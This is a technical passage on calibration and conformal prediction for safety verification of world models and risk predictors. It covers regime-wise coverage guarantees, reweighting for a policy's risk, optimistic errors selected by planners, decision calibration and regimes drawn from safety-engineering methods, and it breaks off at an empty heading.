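For rare harms, one of MCGrad's default settings delays correction most where the model most understates the risk. To avoid fitting noise, the setting requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the cases in each leaf of a tree to reach 20, which for small predicted risks means about 20 predicted harms. If a model forecasts a 0.1 percent risk in a regime where the true risk is 20 percent, a leaf needs about 20,000 cases before MCGrad can correct that regime separately, although 200 cases would already include about 40 harms.

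### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, 2026) apply multicalibration to the probability that a language model's answer is correct. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, answer questions from four benchmarks and then judge whether each answer was right. The initial forecast was the probability it assigned to "True". They corrected this forecast over groups of questions on similar topics and over ten groups defined by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers.

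On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a predictor calibrated only on average over all questions still had a mean squared gap of 0.436 between forecast and accuracy in its worst topic, equivalent to an error of 66 percentage points. Multicalibration over topics reduced the squared gap to 0.090, or 30 points.

Errors could also cancel within a topic. For computer-security questions where the topic-corrected forecast was between 70 and 80 percent, the average forecast was 76 percent and the accuracy 75 percent. But the model was right only half the time when its reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91 percent of the time otherwise. This example rests on fewer than 100 answers, but adding reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the mean squared error of the forecasts on all four benchmarks, by 4.5 to 15 percent. Calibration within topics didn't consistently improve, and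 in the worst topic it got slightly better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. Fedorova and colleagues also report a lower squared error after adding reasoning groups to a predictor of unsafe responses.

They also show that adding a group can make the final predictor less accurate. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer, A, B and C, are correct 100, 0 and 60 percent of the time, and the initial forecasts are 20, 80 and 20 percent. If the only group is "A or B", the algorithm corrects A to 100 and B to 0, and leaves C at 20. If the audit class also includes the group of all answers, the largest available correction raises A and C together to 80 percent. All three kinds then have the same forecast, so the algorithm can no longer separate A from B. With the tolerance in their example, it stops there, and the mean squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.24, compared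 with 0.05 when "A or B" is the only group.

The corrections were less reliable on new kinds of question. Fedorova and colleagues fitted predictors on each benchmark and tested them on the other three. With topic groups alone, the corrected forecasts were worse than the originals in three of the twelve combinations. With both kinds of group, they were worse in one, where the mean squared error rose from 0.233 to 0.269. In that case, the researchers had fitted the predictor on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answers 21 percent of questions correctly, and tested it on a benchmark where the model answers 83 percent correctly.

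## Can prediction intervals be guaranteed regime by regime?

Conformal methods can guarantee the coverage of prediction intervals in every regime on a list chosen in advance, at any sample size and without assumptions about the form of the distribution. They put a margin around the model's predictions without changing the model. These margins are hard to keep narrow when the regimes overlap.

### Split conformal prediction

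Suppose a world model f predicts the gap, in metres, between a car and the nearest vehicle after a manoeuvre. Split conformal prediction turns its predictions into intervals with a permitted miss rate α as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the size of its error on each of n held-out cases, the calibration set.
3. Sort these errors and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the margin q.
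4. For a new case x, report the interval f(x) ± q.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest errors are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.9 metres, the margin is 1.6 metres, and a predicted gap of 12 metres becomes an interval from 10.4 to 13.6.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The interval contains the outcome when that rank is 18 or lower, which happens with probability 18/20. The argument holds for any model, though a bad model will have wide intervals. It also holds for other measures of error, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of measure the most important one in practice. For example, dividing each error by the model's predicted spread gives wider intervals where the predicted spread is larger.

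The 90 percent is an average over calibration sets and new cases. For continuous errors, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 19 calibration cases, true coverage has an 8 percent chance of being below 80 percent. With 999 cases, coverage is typically within one percentage point of 90 percent.

A larger calibration set doesn't help with the average over new cases, which can still hide a regime where most intervals miss.

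### A separate margin for each regime

The table compares four ways of setting 90 percent intervals for the gap, assuming a very large calibration set and model errors whose size is spread evenly between zero and a maximum that depends on the regime. Each entry gives the margin in metres, with the coverage in brackets. The last two methods use only the regimes "all", "wet" and "occluded".

| Regime | Share | Maximum error | Single margin | Separate margins | Widest margin | Quantile regression |
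|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear | 0.70 | 1 | 1.48 (100%) | 0.90 (90%) | 1.48 (100%) | 0.89 (89%) |
| Wet, clear | 0.15 | 2 | 1.48 (74%) | 1.80 (90%) | 3.00 (100%) | 1.93 (97%) |
| Dry, occluded | 0.10 | 2 | 1.48 (74%) | 1.80 (90%) | 3.50 (100%) | 2.45 (100%) |
| Wet, occluded | 0.05 | 5 | 1.48 (30%) | 4.50 (90%) | 3.50 (70%) | 3.50 (70%) |
| All | 1.00 | | 1.48 (90%) | 1.31 (90%) | 2.01 (98.5%) | 1.33 (90%) |

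Split conformal prediction uses the same margin everywhere. Its intervals contain 90 percent of outcomes overall but only 30 percent on wet roads with a blocked view.

When the regimes don't overlap, the remedy is to run steps 2 and 3 separately in each one. Within a regime, the new case's error is again equally likely to have any rank among that regime's errors, so

P(Y in C(X) | X in S) ≥ 1 − α, for every regime S on the list,

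where C(X) is the interval. This is the simplest form of Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter of rectangular grids. In the example, it also reduces the average margin from 1.48 to 1.31 metres, because the common regime no longer needs a margin large enough to compensate for misses elsewhere.

Each regime needs its own calibration cases. A 90 percent interval is infinite in any regime with fewer than nine calibration cases. Out of 1,000 calibration cases, about 50 would be on wet roads with a blocked view, so coverage there would typically be 4 percentage points above or below 90 percent. Overlapping regimes first have to be split into separate cells, which quickly become too numerous to calibrate.

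### The widest margin

Barber and colleagues let the regimes overlap. Their method calculates a margin for each listed regime that has enough calibration cases, and gives each new case the widest margin among the regimes it belongs to. A wet-occluded manoeuvre belongs to "all", "wet" and "occluded", whose margins are 1.48, 3.00 and 3.50 metres, so it gets 3.50 metres.

Every case in a regime then has a margin at least as wide as the regime requires, so coverage is at least 1 − α in every listed regime whose mass is at least a chosen minimum δ. The method uses a slightly higher rank than split conformal prediction to allow for the small chance that such a regime has too few calibration cases to be counted.

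The guarantee sets no upper limit on coverage, so the intervals can be much wider than necessary. In the example, overall coverage rises to 98.5 percent and the average margin to 2.01 metres, over 50 percent more than with separate margins. Finding the widest margin may also take too long when the family of regimes is large. Barber and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently even for the family of all balls.

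### Coverage under every reweighting

A less wasteful method comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start from the fact that full conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α is equivalent to

E[w(X) · (1[Y in C(X)] − (1 − α))] = 0, for every function w.

No useful method can guarantee this for every function w, because of the impossibility theorems described earlier, so the condition is required only for functions in a chosen class W. If W contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If W also contains the function that is 1 inside a regime and 0 outside, the intervals must also have the right coverage within that regime.

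The method also looks for a margin function g(x) in W. To decide whether a possible outcome y belongs in the prediction set for a new case x, it takes three steps:

1. Add the case (x, y) to the calibration set, as if y had happened.
2. Find the g in W with the lowest total pinball loss on the n + 1 errors. This is a quantile regression, which estimates the (1 − α)-quantile of the error as a function of x.
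3. Include y if its distance from f(x) is at most g(x).

If W contains only constants, the result is the split conformal interval. For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the prediction set without testing every possible value of y.

The coverage guarantee follows from the fact that g minimises the loss. Raising the margin of a case slightly changes its pinball loss at a rate of α if its error is below the margin, and −(1 − α) if its error is above. At the minimum, changing g in the direction of any w in W must leave the total loss unchanged to first order. If no error exactly equals its margin, this means that

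Σ_i w(X_i) · (1[error_i ≤ g(X_i)] − (1 − α)) = 0.

The weighted coverage therefore matches its target exactly across the n + 1 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its weighted coverage also matches the target on average.

In practice, some errors do equal their margins, which raises coverage a little. For a list of k regimes and continuous errors, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

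1 − α ≤ P(Y in C(X) | X in S) ≤ 1 − α + k/((n + 1) · P(S)).

With three regimes and 999 calibration cases, coverage on roads with a blocked view, which make up 15 percent of cases, is between 90 and 92 percent. For a regime that makes up only one case in a thousand, the upper limit is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative. The lower limit still holds, but with about one calibration case from that regime, the method can meet it only by returning very wide or infinite intervals there. A randomised version of the method has exactly 1 − α coverage in every listed regime.

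The same theorem covers changes in how often each kind of case occurs. Coverage is at least 1 − α under every reweighting of the cases by a non-negative function in W. Suppose wet roads become four times as common relative to dry ones in winter. This change gives wet roads a weight of 4 and dry roads a weight of 1, which is a combination of "all" and "wet". The intervals therefore keep their 90 percent coverage even if nobody predicted the change, as long as the distribution of outcomes at each x stays the same.

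In the example, quantile regression gives exactly 90 percent coverage on all roads, on wet roads and on roads with a blocked view. Its average margin is 1.33 metres, a third less than the widest-margin method's. It requires more computation because the regression has to take each new case into account. An ordinary quantile regression, fitted once without the new case, requires less, but in simulations Gibbs and colleagues found that its coverage fell notably short when the number of parameters was 5 to 10 percent of the number of calibration cases.

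A richer class W makes the guarantee stronger but the intervals wider. Once W has at least n + 1 free parameters, the regression can fit every error exactly, so the prediction set is the whole real line. A penalty on complicated margin functions prevents this, but coverage may then fall below 1 − α for some reweightings. Gibbs and colleagues show how to estimate the actual coverage for each reweighting, and in a simulation with two local reweightings, their estimates closely matched the observed coverage.

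### Multicalibrated margins

Quantile regression covers only 70 percent of outcomes on wet roads with a blocked view, because that combination isn't on the list. Gibbs and colleagues note that computer scientists call their target multiaccuracy. It has the weakness described earlier for probabilities, which is that errors in coverage can cancel within a regime. Among manoeuvres with a blocked view, coverage is 100 percent where the margin is 2.45 metres and 70 percent where it is 3.50 metres, for an average of 90 percent.

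Multicalibration of quantiles rules this out by requiring the right coverage at each value of the margin:

P(Y in C(X) | X in S, g(X) = t) = 1 − α, for every regime S and every margin t.

Each of the four combinations in the example has its own margin, so this condition exposes the shortfall. The correction algorithm for quantiles would raise the 3.50 metres to 4.50 and produce the separate margins in the table. It would need enough data for every pairing of regime and margin, and would satisfy the condition only approximately. An engineer using the method of Gibbs and colleagues can partly meet the condition by adding regimes defined by the margin that a preliminary model predicts, as long as that model was trained on separate data.

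### Regimes that depend on the outcome

The general form of Mondrian conformal prediction allows regimes that depend on the outcome as well as the features, but the regimes can't overlap. The method of Gibbs and colleagues allows overlap, but its regimes can depend only on the features. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows overlapping regimes that depend on both the outcome and the features. It also allows a case to belong to a regime with some probability, which is useful when the attribute that defines the regime is missing from the data.

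Their method fits a single quantile regression to the calibration set, with a margin g(x, y) that can depend on the outcome. A possible outcome y is in the prediction set if its error is at most g(x, y). The guarantee holds for most calibration sets, and not merely on average over them. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage in every group S differs from 1 − α by at most

(1/P(S)) · (c√(k/n) + k/n + max(α, 1 − α) · √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

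where k is the number of groups and c is a constant the theorem doesn't specify. No method can improve on the dependence on k and n by more than a constant factor. But the bound is loose for moderate samples. With 10,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a group that makes up 15 percent of cases, the last term alone allows a deviation of 18 percentage points.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on predicting income for people in 31 American states, with the state hidden at test time, and on detecting toxic comments. The comments fell into 16 overlapping groups, defined by the demographic group they mentioned and whether they were toxic. On average across the groups in the income data, the method's coverage was closer to the target than that of split conformal prediction or the widest-margin method. On the comments, it was the most accurate method when groups had more than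 500 calibration cases on average. With an average of 250, it did worse than using one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest.

### Coverage after selection

People often look at a model's predictions before deciding which cases to act on. Intervals with the right coverage on average can miss the true value too often in the selected cases. A planner that picks the manoeuvres with the most favourable predictions selects cases this way.

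*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from drug discovery. The prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of the compounds whose set contained only the label "active" were inactive.

Their remedy is to calibrate each selected case only against calibration cases that the rule would have selected in its place. For a selected case j, the method swaps j with each calibration case i in turn and applies the selection rule again. If the rule selects i in j's position, i joins the reference set. The margin then comes from the errors in the reference set, by the same ranking as in split conformal prediction. Before selection, j and the calibration cases are interchangeable. Given that the rule selected j, it is still interchangeable with the cases in the reference set, so

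P(Y_j in C(X_j) | j selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The rule can be complicated and can use the calibration outcomes, but it must not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

For some rules, the reference set is easy to find. Suppose an engineer selects the 50 highest-scoring cases out of 1,000 new ones. The reference set is then every calibration case that scores higher than the highest-scoring new case the engineer rejected. With 1,000 calibration cases from the same distribution, there will be about 50 of these. If there are exactly 50, the 90 percent margin is the 46th smallest of their errors.

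Jin and Ren also tested the method on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care. They selected patients whose ordinary conformal intervals were at most five days long, as a hospital might if it reviewed only the uncertain cases by hand. These short intervals could contain the true length of stay less often than the nominal level, and the new method widened them to restore coverage. In some of the drug-discovery tests, ordinary conformal prediction had higher coverage than needed for the selected compounds, and the new method gave smaller prediction sets.

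Selecting cases by a rule shrinks the calibration set. If the rule is so strict that fewer than nine calibration cases qualify, a 90 percent interval is infinite. The guarantee is also an average over the selected cases, so coverage among them can still vary between wet and dry roads.

### Safety predictions from camera images

A verifier may need limits on the error in a predicted probability rather than an interval for an outcome. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin calculated such limits in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) for three systems controlled from camera images: a simulated racing car, which was safe while on the track; a simulated cart balancing a pole, which was safe while the pole was within 6 degrees of upright; and a small physical car on a two-lane track, which was safe while in the right-hand lane. Their models used a short series of images to predict the probability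 that the system would be safe a given number of frames later.

They first recalibrated the models with standard methods such as isotonic regression. For one neural network on the racing car, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.072 to 0.008 when predicting 60 frames ahead. For the same type of network on the physical car, the ECE fell from 0.280 to 0.075 when predicting 90 frames ahead.

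They then sorted a separate set of cases by predicted chance of safety and divided them into bins of equal size. From each bin they drew many random samples with replacement, and for each sample they recorded the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that were safe. Ranking these gaps as in split conformal prediction gives an error bound for the bin, which should hold for at least 95 percent of further samples. The table shows how often the bounds held on test data.

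| System | Coverage of the 95% bounds | Average bound (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.2% | 9.2 |
| Cart and pole | 96.1% | 4.1 |
| Physical car | 98.5% | 6.3 |

The coverage on test data is more informative than the theorem, because the theorem applies to further samples from the same bin of recorded cases and doesn't by itself guarantee anything about new drives. The bounds are also wide for a safety limit. If the model predicts a 99 percent chance of safety and the bound is 9.2 points, the risk could be as high as about 10 percent.

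The bound also applies to the average over a bin, which is a range of predicted values, not a physical regime. As in any level set, opposite errors on wet and dry roads can cancel within a bin. To find such errors, Mao and colleagues would need a record of which images show a wet road and would have to divide each bin by road surface as well. Each part would then contain fewer cases, which would widen the bounds.

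## Which regimes does a safety claim depend on?

The usefulness of a guarantee for every listed regime depends on which regimes are listed. A safety claim is about a particular policy, the rule that chooses a system's actions, and that policy may visit some states far more often than they appear in the recorded data. The audit class has to include regimes that reveal the model's errors in those states.

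### From recorded data to a policy's risk

Suppose a verifier wants the probability that a single manoeuvre ends in harm when policy π is driving. Let d be the distribution of cases in the data and dπ the distribution of cases the policy meets, where each case x includes both the state and the action. The model's answer is the average of f(x) over dπ, and the correct answer is the average of the true probability p(x). They differ by

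Σ_x dπ(x) · (f(x) − p(x)) = Σ_x d(x) · w(x) · (f(x) − p(x)) = E_d[w(X) · (f(X) − Y)],

where w(x) = dπ(x)/d(x) is how many times more often the policy meets case x than the data do. The last expression is an average over recorded cases, so a verifier who knows w can estimate it before the policy has caused any harm.

This is the multiaccuracy condition with w in place of a regime. If w is a weighted sum of indicators of regimes in the audit class, w(x) = Σ_S c_S · 1[x in S], a multiaccurate predictor gives the correct risk for the policy. If the predictor is only approximately multiaccurate, with |E_d[1[X in S] · (f(X) − Y)]| ≤ α for every S, the error in the policy's risk is at most α · Σ_S |c_S|.

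Suppose a delivery car takes narrow back streets when it rains, so 30 percent of its manoeuvres are on wet roads with a blocked view, compared with 5 percent in the data. The additive forecast is the least-squares fit that is multiaccurate for the groups "all", "wet" and "occluded".

| Regime | Share in data | Share under policy | Weight w | True risk | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
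| Dry, clear | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Wet, clear | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.056 |
| Dry, occluded | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0.069 |
| Wet, occluded | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.121 |
| Average under policy | | | | 0.073 | 0.057 |

The true risk is 7.3 percent per manoeuvre. The constant forecast of 2.45 percent is calibrated on the data but understates this risk by a factor of three. The additive forecast gives 5.7 percent, which is still too low, because no weighted sum of the three regimes equals w. A sum that matches the first three weights gives the wet and occluded combination a weight of 0.57 + 0.43 + 0.93 = 1.93 instead of 6. Multiplying the missing 4.07 by the combination's share of 0.05 and the forecast's error of 0.079 there gives 0.016, which is the full shortfall of 1.6 percentage points. Adding "wet and occluded" to the list of regimes removes this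 shortfall.

The original list is enough for some policies. Suppose a policy doubles the share of manoeuvres with a blocked view, to 30 percent, but leaves the mix of wet and dry roads within each kind of view unchanged. Then w depends only on the view. The true risk and the additive forecast are both 3.5 percent, even though the forecast is wrong in all four regimes.

A verifier that rejects manoeuvres above a risk limit also needs calibration at each predicted value. This follows if the weighted errors cancel within every level set:

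E_d[w(X) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0, for every v.

Dividing by the average weight in the level set gives E[Y | f(X) = v] = v under the policy. A predictor that is multicalibrated over a class containing the weight function w therefore stays calibrated when the distribution of cases changes, as *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains. It also stays multicalibrated if the class contains every regime's indicator multiplied by w.

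### Two assumptions

The identity assumes that the probability of harm given x is the same under the policy as in the data. This can fail even if the roads and cars are identical. Human drivers may overtake on a bend only when they can see through a gap in the hedge that the sensors don't record. Overtaking on such bends looks safe in the data, but a policy that overtakes without checking the gap has a higher risk of harm for the same x. Reweighting by x can't correct this, because x doesn't include what the drivers saw through the gap.

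Wu and colleagues allow the outcome probabilities to change by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the features. If the audit class contains all the resulting weights, no re-mapping of the predictor's outputs can lower its squared error by much in any of the new distributions, but its predictions can still be far from the true probabilities in those distributions.

The identity also requires that the data include every state the policy visits, since w would otherwise be infinite. If a policy spends 2 percent of its time in states missing from the data, the gap between its true risk and the model's estimate can be up to 2 percentage points larger than the audit shows, however large the dataset.

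### One predictor for many populations

Statisticians face the same problem when they study one population and want conclusions about another. They usually estimate a propensity score e(x), the probability that a case with features x, drawn from an even mixture of the two populations, comes from the original one. The weight is then w(x) = (1 − e(x))/e(x), and each new population needs its own score.

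Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that a single predictor can replace these separate scores. Suppose the audit class contains a set of candidate weight functions c, and |E_d[c(X) · (f(X) − Y)]| is at most α for each. Since f(X) − Y always lies between −1 and 1, the error in the new population is at most

α + E_d|w(X) − c(X)|, for every c in the class.

Their theorem compares the predictor with propensity scoring in the same way. In any new population, the predictor's error is at most the error of reweighting by a candidate score, plus α, plus a term for how badly that score fits the change in population. Multiaccuracy is enough for this bound, although they call the condition multicalibration.

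The bound can be loose. For the delivery car, the best additive weights leave E_d|w − c| at 0.20, but the additive forecast is off by only 0.016. This is because its error in the poorly matched regime is 8 percentage points rather than 100.

Kim, Kern and colleagues used one American health survey to predict the share of people in another who would die within 15 years. Each survey had about 20,000 people. The share was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, so using the first figure as the prediction gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, a random forest trained on the first survey to 1.1, and the same forest after multiaccuracy corrections to 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, propensity scoring had almost no error, while the corrected forest overestimated the death rate by 1.8 points and the original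 forest by 6.0.

A second experiment, on voting, shows that the audit class has to match the change in population. The researchers exaggerated the differences between two samples in several ways. Corrections found by ridge regression kept the error low overall. Corrections found by decision trees worked well when a tree had generated the change but left considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* gives a similar guarantee for new populations.

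Engineers can estimate w for a planned policy without waiting for crashes. They can run the policy in simulation, or let it propose manoeuvres while a human drives, and record the cases it would encounter. A classifier trained to distinguish these cases from the original data estimates e(x), and engineers can add the resulting weights to the audit class. Large weights make the check less precise. For the delivery car, E_d[w²] is 2.4, so 10,000 recorded manoeuvres give about as much precision as 4,200 drawn from the policy itself.

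### Does a calibrated world model give correct policy values?

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) states a theorem that a policy's value under the true dynamics equals its value under any calibrated dynamics. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If harm counts as negative reward, a calibrated world model would give the correct level of harm for every policy, which seems to make it unnecessary to consider calibration in particular regimes.

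The proof in the appendix changes what the theorem means, because it requires the model to be calibrated on the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run, and it averages the value over those states. Let σπ be this long-run distribution of states. If the model is calibrated on it, the average predicted probability of each next state equals its true frequency. The next state also has distribution σπ, so both the model and the true dynamics leave σπ unchanged from step to step. If R(s) is the reward in state s and γ is the discount factor, the average reward per step is E_σπ[R(S)] under both, and the value is E_σπ[R(S)]/(1 − γ) under both.

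This argument uses only the average prediction for each next state, so it also applies to a model that ignores the current state and action and always predicts σπ. Such a model gives the right value for this policy but can't help anyone choose a better one. The theorem also doesn't cover the value from a particular starting state, such as the entrance to a blind junction.

For data from another distribution d, the requirement becomes

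E_d[w(S, A) · (T̂(s′ | S, A) − 1[S′ = s′])] = 0, for every next state s′,

where S and A are the current state and action, S′ is the actual next state, and T̂(s′ | S, A) is the model's probability for s′. Since w depends on the policy, comparing 100 policies requires the condition to hold for all 100 weights. Calibration on the data alone isn't enough, since the constant crash forecast has it and gives every policy the same risk.

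The algorithm that Malik and colleagues propose recalibrates the model on pooled data from all earlier versions of the policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition holds for the next version. It does add data from the latest version in every round, which may be one reason it works in practice. In a simulation of stock control for 100 supermarket products, recalibration reduced wasted items and unmet demand from a combined 20,506 units to 16,793. In a simulated running task, it achieved state-of-the-art performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method. These results support recalibration as a way to improve planning, but the experiments didn't test whether the model gives correct values for new policies. *Minimax Model Learning* (2021) addresses that problem more directly by deriving its training loss from the task of evaluating one policy with data from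 another.

### How planning selects optimistic errors

So far the policy has been fixed while the auditor examines the model. But a planner uses the model to choose actions, so w depends on the model's errors. A planner that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will favour actions that are safe and actions whose risk the model underestimates.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 2 percent risk of harm for 99 percent of the possible manoeuvres on a road. For the other 1 percent, it predicts a risk of 0.5 percent, but the true risk is 20 percent. For every 100 road manoeuvres, the data also contain 39 in car parks, which have the same 0.5 percent forecast and never cause harm. One in 40 cases with that forecast is therefore a misjudged road manoeuvre. The average risk among the 40 is 0.5 percent, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

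A planner on the road now compares several randomly drawn manoeuvres and takes the one with the lowest forecast.

| Manoeuvres compared | Chance of choosing a misjudged one | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.5% | 20.0% |

As the planner searches more candidates, the plan it chooses looks safer but becomes more dangerous. When the candidates come from the same distribution as the data, choosing one of n can make any set of cases at most n times as common among the planner's choices as in the data, so an error too rare to matter in the data can dominate those choices. Here, checking calibration within the regime "road" would expose the error, because it separates the misjudged manoeuvres from those in car parks.

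*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures this effect in three released world models. The planners search for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. One widely used method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples again around them and repeats. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. On a task of moving through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

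Scores calculated from the model's own predictions barely distinguished the failed plans from the successful ones. On a task with a robot arm, keeping each action within the range of the training data didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose. Only 3 percent of actions had been outside that range. The failures came from unusual sequences of ordinary actions, which a regime defined by individual actions would miss.

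A small network did help by inferring the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions don't match. It raised final success on the two-room task from 39 to 76 percent. Tian and colleagues trace the failures on this task to position labels in the training data that disagree with the images, so other models may not fail as often. The planners also minimised a distance rather than a probability of harm, so the experiment demonstrates selection but doesn't measure calibration.

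A more powerful optimiser doesn't always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that several planners predicted with the return they received. All the planners overestimated their return, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. A planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than one that used sampling alone. Part of the overestimate was expected, because the value estimates in these models are designed to lean towards high outcomes.

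*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for concern. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. When the set of policies is large enough, a model that distinguishes between policies at all must either rank them exactly in their true order or reverse at least one pair. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

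"Chosen by the planner" is a valid regime, because the choice comes before the outcome. Jin and Ren's selection-conditional intervals apply the same idea to coverage. But every correction to the model changes what the planner chooses, so auditors have to repeat the check on cases chosen with the corrected model.

### Auditing only what changes a decision

A verifier that only approves or rejects manoeuvres doesn't need calibration at every predicted value. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define decision calibration for a chosen set of losses and the decision rules that go with them. For every loss ℓ and rule δ, the expected loss has to be the same whether the outcome Ŷ comes from the predicted distribution or Y comes from reality:

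E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(f(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(f(X)))].

Suppose approving a manoeuvre costs 1 if harm follows and nothing otherwise, while rejecting it always costs t. The best response to a forecast is to approve when f(x) is below t. The cost of rejection is the same on both sides, so for this rule the condition reduces to

E[1[f(X) < t] · (f(X) − Y)] = 0.

The predicted number of harms among approved manoeuvres must equal the actual number. Checking this requires one average over all approved cases, rather than a separate check for each predicted value.

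Zhao and colleagues prove that when decision calibration covers a set of losses and all their best-response rules, decision makers can correctly predict their average loss, and none of them would do better with a rule designed for another loss in the set. The number of examples decision calibration requires grows polynomially with the number of actions and possible outcomes, whereas calibrating the whole predicted distribution can take exponentially many. They tested the method on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, using the example of a hospital deciding whether to treat. The hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the model predicted before correction, but almost matched the prediction afterwards.

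If the risk limit may change, the audit has to cover more rules. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows which of these audits are possible with finite data. An auditor can check every interval of predicted values, which covers every possible limit. They can also estimate how much a decision maker would gain from the best re-mapping that keeps the predictions in order. But no finite sample is enough to estimate the gain from the best of all re-mappings, or even from the best one that changes gradually with the prediction.

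Decision calibration is still only an average over all cases. With a 5 percent limit, the constant crash forecast passes the test because it predicts the right total number of crashes, yet the verifier approves every manoeuvre on wet roads with a blocked view. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't apply to individual decisions, and that decision rules which use x directly require multicalibration. For a policy whose weights w are a sum of regimes, an auditor can combine the two ideas by checking

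E_d[1[X in S] · 1[f(X) < t] · (f(X) − Y)] = 0, for every regime S in the audit class.

A single calibration check per regime can miss errors that cancel among the approved cases. If half of these cases have a forecast of 1 percent and a true risk of 4 percent, and the other half have a forecast of 4 percent and a true risk of 1 percent, the average forecast equals the average risk and the check finds no error. A planner that picks the case with the lowest forecast will always choose from the more dangerous half.

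### Regimes from safety engineering

The weights of a known policy show which situations it reaches, but engineers also need to define regimes before the policy is final. Safety engineering already produces lists of conditions, and a condition can serve as a regime if a computer can check whether a case meets it before the outcome is known.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers designed an automated system to handle, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Each condition becomes a rule about a recorded feature, such as "rainfall above 2 mm an hour". Ten attributes with four values each give 40 single conditions, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples, which is a manageable audit class. But an ODD describes where the system may operate rather than where it is dangerous, so it can divide harmless motorway driving into hundreds of regimes and have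 no entry for a hidden driveway. It also usually describes the surroundings but not the planned action.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, includes actions. Analysts list the losses to prevent, draw the system as controllers and feedback loops, and ask when it would be unsafe for a controller to give each control action, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. For example, "the car starts to overtake when an oncoming vehicle is too close" becomes the regime of all cases where the action is "overtake" and the gap is shorter than the manoeuvre needs. STPA can miss interactions that aren't in the analysts' diagram. Its conditions also often depend on facts the sensors may not detect, such as an oncoming vehicle behind a hill.

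ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a component failing. Engineers following it identify triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that can lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, low sun reflected from a wet road might hide lane markings from a camera. The membership rule could be a wet surface, a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and a heading within 20 degrees of it. The standard distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and a list of triggering conditions covers only the known ones. A separate world model also won't necessarily mispredict harm in the conditions that impair the car's camera.

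States near the boundary of the safety specification matter because a small error there can reverse the verifier's decision. If the specification requires a gap of two metres, the regime could contain every manoeuvre with a predicted gap between one and three metres. This rule depends on the model's prediction, so it misses dangerous cases that the model predicts will be far from the boundary. A margin calculated from measured distance and speed avoids part of this problem.

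Engineers can check these lists against a policy by fitting the policy's estimated weights as a sum of the listed regimes and looking for cases where the fit is poor. For the delivery car and the regimes "all", "wet" and "occluded", the fit is worst on wet roads with a blocked view, so the list is missing the combination of "wet" and "occluded". Algorithms can also search the outcomes for regimes that nobody listed.

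### When membership is an estimate

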